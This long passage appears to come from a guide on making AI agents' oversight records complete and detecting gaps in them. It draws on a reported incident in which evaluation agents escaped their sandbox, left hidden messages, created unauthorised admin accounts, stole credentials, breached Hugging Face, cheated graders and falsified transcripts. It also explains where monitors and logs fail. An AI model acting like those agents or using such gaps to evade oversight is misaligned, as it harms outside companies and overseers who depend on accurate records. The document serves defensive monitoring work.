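In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal repository called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory on 8 July. They also left one another messages in the names of Artifactory folders, and later shared stolen credentials there. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

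When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had attacked the company. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights. Staff traced this to the evaluation, and a day later they found evidence of their agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which had joined the attack.

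Several cells in the evaluations row of OpenAI's map would have been full. The company had stored transcripts with the reasoning text, and METR's team worked with about 1,300 of them, although its data was missing a small fraction of the activity. Artifactory, a package repository, had kept over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files simply because it stores files and folders. If agents can write to a shared service, its contents belong on the map too, though few people would think to list a package repository among their oversight records.

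The important empty cell was the one for the monitor that reads reasoning text. OpenAI had long run such a monitor, but writes that it had concentrated on internal coding "rather than research workloads", so these agents ran without it. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its production safeguards for the evaluation, to measure what the models could do without them.

The processes for the gravest risks in OpenAI's written policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), cover models that the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases internally". Someone who took the map's rows from that document could easily have left out the row for research evaluations.

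Because the transcripts existed, investigators could still examine why the agents had behaved this way. OpenAI compared the message board with the test results and found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 (of 898) that no model had ever solved. An agent's transcript alone would not have shown that its task was probably impossible. Outsiders lack the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, another record that Kirgis and colleagues consider essential. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish it, so readers can't judge whether its wording encouraged the agents' behavior.

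#### Would the monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The dates make this plausible. Agents began using the message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, about 60 hours later. The monitor would have had to detect the problem within roughly the first 36 hours. There would have been plenty of evidence, since the agents had filled the board with ideas for cheating. OpenAI also found that the models' reasoning was very explicit when they tried to deceive the automated graders.

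But this is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so it already knew what to look for. The technical report gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that paged staff about every harmless oddity would also have paged them about this incident. METR did not check the claim, which was outside the scope of its investigation. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had seen earlier warnings without permanently stopping the evaluations. The estimate is fairly good evidence that the empty cell mattered, but poor evidence of how the monitor would handle agents that write less openly about their plans.

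OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and wants to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It is also introducing a common baseline for all its research environments, covering logins and permissions, network activity, and changes to the systems that manage the computers. It will put more sensors on individual machines to detect events such as an agent gaining extra privileges. According to SecurityWeek, the new monitoring of models uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything unusual to automated investigators.

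eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing that the monitored workloads need. If OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would use about a sixth of its total computing. The company also stopped part of its training for two weeks, partly to extend the monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Since monitoring can take this much computing and time, a map can help a company decide where to start. Storing a transcript usually takes far fewer resources than having another model read it, so a company that lacks the resources to monitor a row can at least record it.

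### Finding rows that nobody listed

A plan to cover every workload can be only as complete as the list of workloads. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the research model's family. On 29 July, they found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, with little traffic. They had missed it during a company-wide search, so an ordinary survey that asks each team to list its agents would probably miss more.

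To find missing rows, it helps to use a source kept for another purpose in which workloads almost always leave traces. Each of the following sources has its own blind spots.

Compute bills can reveal workloads missing from the map, because someone has to account for the money spent running a model. If a cluster's accounts show 9,400 chip-hours in a week and the mapped workloads explain only 9,100, somebody used the other 300, and the billing code may identify the team. A business that rents its models can make the same comparison using the provider's invoice. If the energy supplier's map lists three agents but its invoice shows charges for five access keys, it has two keys to trace. Bills are good at revealing large workloads, but a checkpoint with little traffic could easily be lost in the ordinary error of the accounts, and a contractor who uses a personal subscription won't appear in them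 at all.

**Credentials.** An agent needs a login or key for almost every tool it uses. An organisation can list all active credentials and ask who issued each one and for which workload. Agents can also create their own credentials. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents made themselves two administrator accounts in Artifactory. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July, while investigating an outage. A daily check for accounts that staff had not created could have revealed the two accounts more than a week earlier. A list of credentials is less useful when workloads share them. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so the list would have had one entry for all of them.

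**Network traffic.** Requests to a model, or from a machine running one, cross a network that usually has its own logs. If a server regularly contacts a model provider but appears in no row, that needs an explanation. Traffic that passes through a shared service is harder to trace. OpenAI's agents sent requests to the internet through Artifactory, so a log of outgoing traffic might have listed Artifactory as the sender without identifying the agents.

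Companies that run their own models can also log which machines read the weight files. A model can't run until a machine loads its weights from storage, so this log could reveal even a small workload that hardly shows up in the bills. The log would not help a company that reaches its models through a provider, and it would miss copies that someone had already moved elsewhere.

The OpenAI incident alone is too little evidence to rank these sources, but it suggests using several. Three signals drew the company's attention to its agents: scanning of its internal network in June, an outage in early July and unusual use of access rights on 19 July. None of these signals came from a monitor of reasoning text or depended on the workload being listed correctly.

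The sources also have to be independent of the map. If the billing system takes its list of workloads from the same register as the map, any workload missing from the register will be missing from both. Agents should also be unable to change the sources. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such access might be able to remove its own traces from the source meant to reveal it, though OpenAI does not say that its agents interfered with the sensors.

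### Intended and working coverage

A cell in the map shows what somebody intended or believes. Before April 2026, an honest map of Anthropic's workloads would probably have shown biological classifiers on the contractor platforms, though they had been recording nothing there for months. The map would have been wrong in the row where an investigator most needed it to be right, and checking it against the company's policies would only have made the wrong entry look correct.

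Even a record that arrives may be false. The agents in the OpenAI incident wanted to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and some found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such substitutions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive, but METR had not seen that report before it published its own. An organisation mapping its records would be safer keeping a second record outside the agent's environment, such as the tool's own log of the commands it received.

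OpenAI is adding automated probers, programs that regularly test whether its controls work as intended. These could narrow the gap between intended and working coverage, depending on what they check. A prober that tries to reach a forbidden website and fails shows only that the block works. To test the oversight record as well, it has to check that the resulting log entry and alert appear where an investigator would look for them. The organisation can then write the date of the last successful test in the cell and start its next round with the cells that have no date.

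## Automatic checks for silent sources and mismatched counts

A successful test shows only that a record arrived on the day of the test. Recording could stop an hour later, and the test date in the map would still look recent for weeks. Between tests, software can continuously compare the records that arrive with a prediction based on the source's usual rate, sequence numbers in the records, or another system's count of the same events.

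### How long a silence is too long

The simplest check needs only the time of the last record from each source. Every minute or so, a program raises an alarm if a source has been quiet for longer than a set limit, though choosing that limit is hard.

If events arrive independently at an average rate λ, the chance that none arrives in a stretch of length *t* is:

P(silence) = e^(−λ*t*)

For a false-alarm chance of *p*, the limit is therefore *t* = ln(1/*p*) ÷ λ. If *p* is one in a million, ln(1/*p*) is about 13.8, so the alarm should sound once the source has been silent for the time it normally takes to produce about 14 events. A source with 120 events an hour reaches that limit after about 7 minutes, but one with 2 events a day takes about 7 days.

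The one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm applies to each interval between events. A source with 120 events an hour has about a million intervals a year, so it would set off about one false alarm a year. An organisation with 500 such sources would get about ten a week. The source with 2 events a day has only 730 intervals a year, so if its owner also accepts one false alarm a year, the limit can drop to 3.3 days.

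An alarm for a silent source should sound before the source deletes its own copy of the missing logs. *Injecting chaos experiments into security log pipelines*, an article on testing log systems, describes a scenario in which a responder to a malware attack finds that the monitoring system has collected no firewall logs for over a week. The firewall keeps only the last 48 hours of logs. If an alarm had sounded within 48 hours of the logs stopping, staff could have copied the missing entries from the firewall. For OpenClaw's runtime logs, the alarm would have to sound within 24 hours, because that is how long OpenClaw keeps them.

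A silence alarm is also poor at detecting partial loss. Suppose a source produces 120 events an hour, the limit is 6.9 minutes, and records go missing at random:

| Share of records lost | Average wait until the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| All | 7 minutes |
| 90 percent | 15 minutes |
| 50 percent | 17 hours |
| 10 percent | 97 days |
| None (a false alarm) | 347 days |

Counting over a longer period makes partial losses easier to detect. This source should produce 2,880 events a day, with a standard deviation of about 54, so losing a tenth of them would stand out after one day. At many businesses, though, Sunday's count is lower than Monday's by far more than a tenth, and the rule has to allow for that. No such rule would detect the supplier's one missing transcript.

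Some silence alarms also fail because of how people write the query. When a query counts each source's events over the last hour, many log tools return only the sources that sent at least one. A rule that alerts on any count below ten then never fires for a source that sent none. To avoid this, the program has to start from a separate list of expected sources, such as the rows of the coverage map.

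### Bursts of agent traffic, and heartbeats

The formula assumes that events arrive independently, but an agent's tool calls don't. Suppose the supplier's agent works through a batch of emails every two hours, making 240 calls in 20 minutes and then none for 100 minutes. The average is still 120 an hour, but a 7-minute limit would cause a false alarm after every batch, or twelve a day, and staff would soon mute the alarm. A two-hour limit would stop the false alarms, but the log could lose a whole batch before anyone was alerted.

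Calls within a batch also depend on one another. An agent may make thirty calls in a minute and then wait an hour for a clerk's approval. An alarm works better if it goes off only when a run is in progress and no record has arrived for, say, ten minutes. The program then has to get the list of runs in progress from something other than the log, such as the scheduler that starts them.

Heartbeats remove the need to predict traffic. *Decision Records* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that most audit software writes a record only when something happens, so an event that never happens leaves nothing to find. A heartbeat gives the receiver something to expect even when the agent is idle. If a source sends one every minute and the network loses 1 in 100 at random, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. For the source with 2 events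 a day, the alarm can therefore sound after about three minutes instead of 7 days. Network faults also come in bursts, so a real limit would need to be somewhat longer.

A heartbeat tests only the parts of the system it passes through, so Anthropic's feedback platforms could have sent normal heartbeats throughout the eleven months in which they recorded no verdicts.

### CloudTrail's hourly digests

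Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a signed version of the heartbeat in CloudTrail, its service for recording actions in a customer's cloud account. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail can deliver a digest file every hour. The digest lists the log files that CloudTrail delivered in that hour and a hash of each, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It also contains the signature of the previous digest, so a customer can tell if someone has deleted a digest.

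CloudTrail delivers a digest even when an hour has no activity; that digest contains an empty list of files. The customer can therefore distinguish an hour in which CloudTrail delivered no logs from an hour for which the evidence is missing.

To check the logs, the customer runs a command that starts with the latest digest and works backwards. It verifies each digest's signature and then compares every listed log file with its hash. If a digest is missing or invalid, the command reports the period it can't validate.

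The totals can still mislead a hurried reader. In a sample output from AWS, one of 23 digests fails its signature check, yet the last line lists 63 of 63 log files as valid. The command can't check the files listed in the bad digest and appears to leave them out of the total. An alarm based on the share of valid log files would not have gone off.

Digests cover only the files that CloudTrail delivered, so they can't reveal an event that CloudTrail never wrote to a file. CloudTrail also stops creating digests if someone turns validation off. In an example from AWS, a customer turns it off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January, and CloudTrail never creates digests for the eight days between. The next digest starts a new chain, so its fields for the previous digest's details are blank. An auditor who finds such blanks in the middle of a year should ask what happened just before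 that digest.

Validation is on by default for new trails (CloudTrail's name for a logging configuration) created in the web console. On the command line, it requires an extra option, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. An engineer who sets up dozens of accounts with a script could easily leave the option out of all of them. The validation command also has to run on a schedule, with failures sent to someone who will act on them, because the digests alone can help an investigator but don't warn anyone.

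### Sequence numbers

If the sender numbers every record, the receiver can detect a single missing record among thousands without a baseline for normal traffic. When record 1,006 arrives straight after 1,004, record 1,005 is either late or lost. The receiver waits briefly for it and sends an alert if it still hasn't arrived.

*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010; RFC 5848) describes a careful version of this for syslog, a widely used protocol for sending log messages between machines. The sender leaves its ordinary messages unchanged and follows them with a signature block. The block gives the number of the first message it covers, how many messages it covers (up to 99), and the hash of each one in order.

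Suppose a block contains the hashes of seven messages, starting with message 1,001. The receiver hashes each message it has and finds a match for every hash in the block except the fourth, so message 1,004 is missing or altered. If the next block to arrive starts at 1,015 instead of 1,008, a whole block is missing, and a separate counter of blocks will also have skipped a number. The sender can transmit each block several times, because the receiver can't verify any of the messages a block covers without that block.

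The check takes a little time because the sender waits before issuing a block. Kelsey and colleagues suggest a maximum wait of five minutes in an ordinary installation, or 30 seconds where staff need to verify messages quickly. They warn that a message cut short in transit no longer matches its hash. They require software to handle messages of up to 2,048 bytes, about a page of text, but support for longer ones is optional. An agent's transcript can be hundreds of times that length, so an operator would have to split it or make sure that every machine on the route accepts long messages.

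#### Losses that leave no jump

A gap in the message numbers shows up only when a later number arrives. If a machine sends message 1,007, loses the next five and then fails for good, the receiver has an unbroken sequence ending at 1,007. Signed syslog doesn't solve this. After a restart, its numbers begin again at 1 under a new session number, which shows that the machine restarted but not how far the old sequence got. An idle machine also sends no signature blocks, since each block must cover at least one message.

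One remedy is to include the latest sequence number in each heartbeat. If the last record to arrive is 1,007 and the next heartbeat gives 1,012, five records are missing. With this check, only records made after the last heartbeat can be lost undetected.

The end of an agent's run often matters most. *HANSARD* proposes separate sequences for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations, with an alarm as soon as the next entry in a sequence reveals a gap. But if an agent's last action is the harmful one, there may be no next entry to reveal that its record is missing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for agents, requires every session to end with a closing record. A session without one has either lost its final records or crashed, and both are worth investigating. For high-risk systems, the format also requires a record before any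 action that changes something outside the agent, so that evidence of the attempt exists even if the agent's machine fails halfway through.

If a tool isn't connected to the log, its actions never receive numbers, so they can't leave a gap in the sequence. *HANSARD* therefore requires a list of the unrecorded channels before anyone claims the log is complete.

It also matters which program assigns the numbers. In the refund case, the forwarder discarded a transcript because it was too long. If the agent's software had numbered its transcripts before handing them over, the numbers reaching the central store would have had a gap in March. There would have been no gap if the forwarder had numbered only the messages it sent.

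Filtering causes the opposite problem. If the supplier sends security messages to one store and everything else to another, but numbers them all in one sequence, each store will have frequent gaps in its numbering. A gap could then mean that a message was lost or that it went to the other store. Kelsey and colleagues let senders number each group of messages separately for this reason.

### What a hash chain cannot show

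A hash chain can reveal changes to its entries, but not an event that the software never recorded, because the next entry links to the previous one as usual. The chain also still passes verification if its newest entries are missing, because the remaining entries form a shorter valid chain.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a system that decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead and adds each decision to a hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed that it had saved a decision before the decision was safely on disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs. Seven decisions that the system had already sent out vanished from the record, yet all five hash chains still verified.

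Shaw found the seven because the program that sent the requests kept its own list of the answers. Each request had a unique identifier, so he could look for every answered request in the chain.

### Reconciling two counts

Shaw's comparison is an example of reconciliation, which needs two lists of the same events from different systems. For tool calls, these can be the logs of the agent's software and of the system that received the calls. Every night, a program counts each type of operation in both lists and raises an alarm wherever the counts differ.

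Suppose the energy supplier does this for one day. Looking up a customer takes two database statements, and every other operation takes one.

| Operation | Calls in the agent's log | Statements expected | Statements in the database's log | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Change an address | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Change bank details | 14 | 14 | 21 | 7 |
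| Total | 1,274 | 2,474 | 2,481 | 7 |

The totals differ by only 0.3 percent, which a rule with a 1 percent tolerance would ignore. But seven of the day's changes to bank details, a third of the total, have no record in the agent's log. The database's log gives the time and sending machine for each statement, and all seven came from a server that runs the agent at night with an old version of the database tool, which nobody had connected to the agent's log. The supplier still can't explain the seven changes, but it learns of the gap the next morning instead of six weeks later.

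The example assumes that a look-up takes exactly two statements. If a software update made it three, the program would report 1,200 unmatched statements the next day. For this reason, Doğru (2026), in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, another draft submitted to the IETF, forbids one-to-one comparison of the two counts. Doğru's procedure instead checks whether any access record names the table that a group of statements touched. This is more robust but less sensitive because, as Doğru acknowledges, a single record naming a table can clear any number of statements against it. The 14 recorded changes could therefore keep the other seven from being flagged. For a few high-risk operations, it is probably worth keeping the expected counts up to date and accepting some false alarms.

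Doğru also replaces a simple pass or fail with five possible results for each item: matched, active without a record, recorded without activity, excluded by a stated rule, or undecided. The program may not count an undecided item as matched. Differences between clocks cause many of the undecided cases. In one case Doğru reports, a three-second difference made it look as though someone had bypassed the recording system. At 30 calls a second, a difference of that size would move about 90 calls across midnight into the wrong day's count.

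If the database's counters go down during the period, someone has reset or altered them, and the whole comparison fails. Doğru reasons that an attacker who can reset counters "must gain an error, not a clean report".

Matching individual identifiers avoids most of these problems if the target system can store each call's identifier. It also finds errors that cancel out in a count. In Shaw's tests, 65 calls had two records each after a cache crashed, and in a plain count those 65 extra records could have hidden 65 missing ones.

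Extra entries in the agent's log aren't always a fault. In Shaw's main tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision that never reached the requesting program. A recorded approval is therefore weak evidence that the action took place, and an investigator needs the target system's log to confirm it.

#### Model calls and the bill

For model calls, the second count can come from the provider's bill. Suppose the supplier's log contains 40,000 model calls for one day and the provider's usage report shows 41,500. Some of the difference may have harmless causes. The software may have retried failed requests and logged only the last attempt, or the provider's day may end at a different hour. If these causes usually account for a gap of 1 percent, this gap of 3.6 percent needs an explanation.

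Checking the bill would not have revealed the missing refund transcript. If that run made a dozen model calls, they were 0.03 percent of the day's total. Finding a single missing run requires the provider's identifier for each request.

However, the bill has the advantage that another company keeps it. If one administrator controls both the agent's log and the database's log, that person can remove an event from both. Comparing the logs also won't reveal events that neither system recorded, although the overlap between the two logs can help estimate how many there are.

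### Who watches the alarm

Any of these checks can stop without notice, just like the recording it monitors. If the silence alarm is a query on the central log store, it stops when the store crashes. The alarm may also depend on the same network, login or message queue as the records. If a shared component fails, staff see no alarms, just as they do when everything is working.

An ordinary health check may not help, because it may show only that the process is running. In Shaw's tests, a program queried the system's health check four times a second, and the check kept responding through every fault except those in which Shaw killed the service itself. During several of the other faults, the service was refusing nearly all requests because it couldn't complete or record its decisions.

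CloudTrail has a related weakness. If a customer misconfigures permissions on the storage location, some or all digests may not arrive. AWS records the delivery error in a status field, but the customer has to run a command to read it. After the customer fixes the permissions, CloudTrail tries to deliver the missing digests, possibly out of order, so the chain may look broken for a while. An alarm on broken chains should allow for this, or staff will learn to ignore the alarm.

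It is better for the checking program to send its own heartbeat to a service outside the system it watches, with a separate login and way of reaching staff. The outside service pages someone if the heartbeat doesn't arrive. The heartbeat should include how much the program checked, for example "41 sources checked, none silent". If a configuration change removes half the sources, the number will drop to about 20, and the outside service can also raise an alarm about that.

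The outside service can fail too. A third service watching it could also fail, so at some point a person has to check that an alarm still reaches someone. *Injecting chaos experiments into security log pipelines* recommends testing the alarms at least once a year, but reports that teams usually test a log pipeline when they build it and then rely entirely on the alarm. Even with a yearly test, a broken alarm could go unnoticed for almost twelve months. For the few sources an investigation would depend on most, it would be safer to pause the records on purpose every month and see whether anyone gets paged.

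## Estimating how many records are missing

Even if every alarm works and none has sounded for a year, the energy supplier doesn't know whether it is losing one record in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. To estimate the loss, it can perform known actions and count how many leave a record. It can also take a sample of real events from another source and check whether each is in the log, or compare two incomplete logs to estimate how many events both missed.

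### Planted test events

Suppose a tester plants *n* test events and finds a record of every one. The log may still be losing records, since one that loses 1 in 1,000 will usually pass a test of 100. If the loss rate is *p* and each record goes missing independently, the chance of a clean result is:

P(all arrive) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the loss rate at which the chance of getting *n* clean results falls to 5 percent. For small *p*, it is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3. After 300 clean results, the tester can therefore claim a loss rate of at most 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of getting 300 clean results would have been less than 5 percent.

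If one of the 300 records fails to arrive, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent requires 3,000 records with none missing. With a bound of 1 percent, a supplier with 1,000 agent runs a week could still be losing ten transcripts a week.

The bound applies to real records only if they go missing as often as planted ones. The supplier's forwarder discards only long messages, so 300 short test messages would all have arrived. A test can also miss a fault because of its timing. If a log collector jams for two days a month, a test that plants 300 events on one random afternoon would miss the fault more than nine times in ten. If the tester plants ten a day for a month, about 20 will fall within those two days.

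#### How one workload escapes

Suppose the supplier has 12 workloads, and one of them, a night-time server that handles 0.5 percent of all actions, records nothing. If the tester spreads 300 events across the workloads in proportion to their traffic, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the events runs on that server. The test would then find no missing records, and the bound of 1 percent would be true, but an investigator who needed a record from that server would find none.

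Dividing the events equally, with 25 for each workload, is better. The first event on the night-time server would then reveal the problem. The bound for the other workloads would be weaker, since 25 clean results support only "at most 11 percent" for each. That is probably acceptable for most workloads, and the tester can plant more events in the few that can do serious harm.

### Scripted tests of health-record software

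Losses that depend on the type of action need a different test. If a log never records a certain action, repeating the other actions 300 times won't reveal the gap. The tester needs a script with as many different actions as possible.

In *Modifying Without a Trace* (2012), Jason King, Ben Smith and Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University ran scripts of this kind on three open-source health-record systems, where a hospital may need to know which employee opened whose file. They listed 16 general types of event that an audit log should contain, such as viewing data or changing access rights. They also performed 58 specific actions taken from the criteria for certifying such software and looked for each one in the log. King (2013) lists viewing data, granting privileges to users and opening the audit log itself among the actions that went unrecorded.

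*Use of Affordable Open Source Systems by Rural/Small-Practice Health Professionals* (Williams, Vouk and Halladay, 2012) reports results from a follow-up that used the same 16 event types and 58 tests. OpenEMR, a widely used open-source system, passed 37 of the 58 tests (63.8 percent). Tolven, another open-source system, and a proprietary system each passed less than 11 percent, or at most six tests.

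In *Log Your CRUD*, King (2014) took 30 tests from the procedures the US government had approved for certifying health-record systems and added the log entry each should produce. An entry passed only if it recorded the time, the patient, the user, the type of action and the data involved. King ran the tests on default installations of four open-source systems, three of them certified in the United States. Of the 90 tests that applied, 61 failed.

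OpenEMR did best, with 17 passes and 10 failures. By default, it logged database queries except those that only read data, and this gap accounted for seven of the failures. A tester who planted 300 changes to patients' records might have found all 300 in the log and concluded that it was almost complete. But according to a 2011 survey that King cites, the most commonly reported privacy breaches were employees snooping in the records of colleagues, friends and relatives. An investigator would therefore most often ask who had read a record, which the default log didn't show.

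Read logging was off by default because, with it on, opening a single patient's summary produced 80 entries within two seconds. Tolven, by contrast, wrongly recorded updates as additions, which caused four failures. An investigator reading its log would have seen that someone entered data, but not that the new data had replaced something.

These systems are more than a decade old, so their pass rates can't be used to judge current software, but the method works well for agents too. A script for the supplier's agent should use every tool to both read and write. It should also include calls that fail, requests that a clerk refuses, and tasks that the agent hands to another agent.

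Writing a good script is harder than running it. For the 2016 dissertation *Measuring the Forensic-ability of User Activity Logs*, King asked 103 graduate students to read descriptions of what software does and identify the events it must log. They did poorly, and rules King had developed for the task did not significantly help. King suspects that the students had too little time and training to apply the rules properly. Still, the result is a reason to have several people write the script independently and then merge their versions.

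### Tracing a sample from another source

Planted events are artificial, and staff can plant them only where they know a workload exists. Tracing starts with real events, which an investigator samples at random from a source kept for another purpose. The investigator then looks for each event's oversight record.

METR did this during its investigation of OpenAI's agents, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It had about 1,300 transcripts and a separate copy of the message board the agents had used. It randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each message.

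| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

For three of the messages without an action, the agent's transcript ended before the agent, or a program it had started, wrote the message. For two others, the relevant part of the transcript disappeared when the agent's container (the isolated environment it ran in) was reset.

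METR concluded that it held a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. With 93 successes in 100, the 95% interval runs from about 86 to 97 percent. The board held roughly 63,000 such messages, so the actions behind about 2,000 to 9,000 of them were probably missing from the transcripts. METR also judged that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity. That is slightly more confident than the sample alone supports, because the interval for 99 in 100 starts just below 95 percent.

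#### A check that changed the investigation

An earlier round of tracing had a much worse result. METR then had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three. The interval for 3 in 15 is wide, from about 4 to 48 percent, but all of it is below half, so METR was probably missing more than half of the relevant activity.

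OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent. It then gave METR nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the board's address, though METR already had some of them. METR learned only from this larger set that agents had altered some of the records. Without the tracing, the investigators could have assumed that 285 very long transcripts were the complete set.

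The sample could not include agents that read the board but never posted, and it was more likely to include those that posted often. Agents also communicated in other places, which the sample did not cover. The searcher makes mistakes too. When OpenAI looked again for the writers of the 15 messages, it found six instead of three. A missed match makes the records look less complete than they are, while a false match makes them look more complete.

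#### Tracing before anything goes wrong

The supplier could run this check without waiting for an incident. Every quarter, it could draw 100 changes to bank details from the database's own log and look for the transcript and approval behind each. If staff find both records for all 100 changes, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the loss. The sample should include the oldest changes that the supplier might still have to explain, because their transcripts may have since expired.

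Nightly reconciliation compares every event, so it is better than tracing at finding missing entries. Tracing takes more work per event, but the person or model doing it can also judge whether the record explains what happened. METR's categories suit this purpose. "Found the run but not the reason for the change" points to poor fidelity, and "found no run at all" points to a gap in coverage. Tracing can't find actions that leave no mark in the other source. If the agent only read a customer's file, the database may have no record of it to sample.

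### Estimating what two logs both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many events are missing from two logs. If the logs contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ events and share *m* of them, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

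Suppose the agent's log has 900 entries for a week, the database's log has 800, and 720 events appear in both. The database's log therefore contains 80% of the events in the agent's log. If it also contains 80% of all events, the total is 800 / 0.8 = 1,000. The two logs together hold 980 different events, so about 20 are in neither. The usual 95% interval for the total is 990 to 1,010, which corresponds to 10 to 30 events missing from both logs.

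The calculation assumes that events missing from one log are no more likely than other events to be missing from the second. Suppose there were 1,100 events, and a network outage kept 100 of them out of both logs. The logs would still have 900 and 800 entries, with 720 in common, so the estimate would still be 1,000, with an interval of 990 to 1,010. But 120 events would be missing from both logs instead of 20, and the calculation could not detect the other 100 because it uses only those three counts.

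#### A test on agent logs

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether the method can work for AI agents. Two programs on a laptop replayed recorded agent sessions, while a central ledger counted every action. Theodoro could therefore compare each estimate with the true number. The estimates themselves used three incomplete records:

- traces sent by the software that made the calls
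- the access log on the receiving side
- the end state, meaning what the environment contained when the run was over, including any messages sent out

Each run lasted about two minutes and had between 316 and 353 actions. During each run, Theodoro simultaneously shut down the two programs that forwarded the traces and the access log, then restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8 percent of the actions were missing from all three records.

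Theodoro chose the estimation method and the standard for success before the main runs. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). The estimate was typically off by about 4 actions. A method that counted gaps in the sequence numbers was typically off by 14, but it did not use the end state.

However, Theodoro had planned 300 runs and set 23 aside for technical faults, most of which happened when the laptop had gone to sleep or was running on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is 90 percent, and the result no longer shows that the method meets its standard. Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, because 20 of the 23 runs left a full record, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those.

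#### Why the end state mattered

With only the traces and the access log, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. As in the supplier's example, the two forwarding programs stopped together, so both logs lost many of the same actions, and the overlap between the remaining entries made them look nearly complete. In another 51 runs, Theodoro gave each forwarding program its own outage and also permanently shut down one of the two programs replaying the sessions. The interval from the two logs alone contained the true number in 9 of these runs, compared with 49 when the end state was included. Because of the extra shutdown, these runs can't show how well the two logs would work if only their forwarding programs failed, at unrelated times.

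The end state was the more useful second list because an action's chance of surviving in it had little to do with whether the forwarding programs were running at the time. This was true even though it omitted the most actions, about 40 percent, because agents had later overwritten or undone their results. The access log missed 30 percent and the traces 19 percent.

Across all 277 runs, the traces and access log together held 76,617 actions, the end state held 55,517, and 46,294 were in both the end state and at least one of the logs. The formula gives a total of 91,881, and the true total was 92,092. The estimate was this close because the end state showed nearly the same share of the actions missing from both logs (59.6 percent) as of the other actions (60.4 percent).

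For the energy supplier, the equivalent of the end state is the customer database on Friday evening, provided that it shows who last changed each field. If the agent changed an address twice, the database would show only the second change, but a forwarder crash on Tuesday would not remove that day's changes from it.

#### Six conditions

Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only when six conditions are met. The table shows the share of trials in which the 95% interval contained the true number of missing records when one condition was not met. Except for the fourth condition, the figures come from tests in which Theodoro simulated removing entries from complete logs.

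| Condition | Result when it failed |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter of all actions is available | With such a counter, nobody needs an estimate |
| Records of the same action match exactly, through an identifier that the model can't change | 89 percent in one environment and 40 percent in another when software matched records by what the action did; 95 percent in both with exact matching |
| At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it took, and neither loses a batch as a whole | 76 percent when agents could run many actions through a script that the logs recorded as one call; 34 to 61 percent when logs listed the actions but lost each script's entries together |
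| One of the records is of a different kind, such as the end state | 4 percent with the traces and access log alone |
| Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest | 19 percent when the logs lost a fifth more of the operations that the end state could not show |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56 percent when the logs lost 12 actions in a row; 95 percent in a similar test with an interval two and a half to three times as wide |

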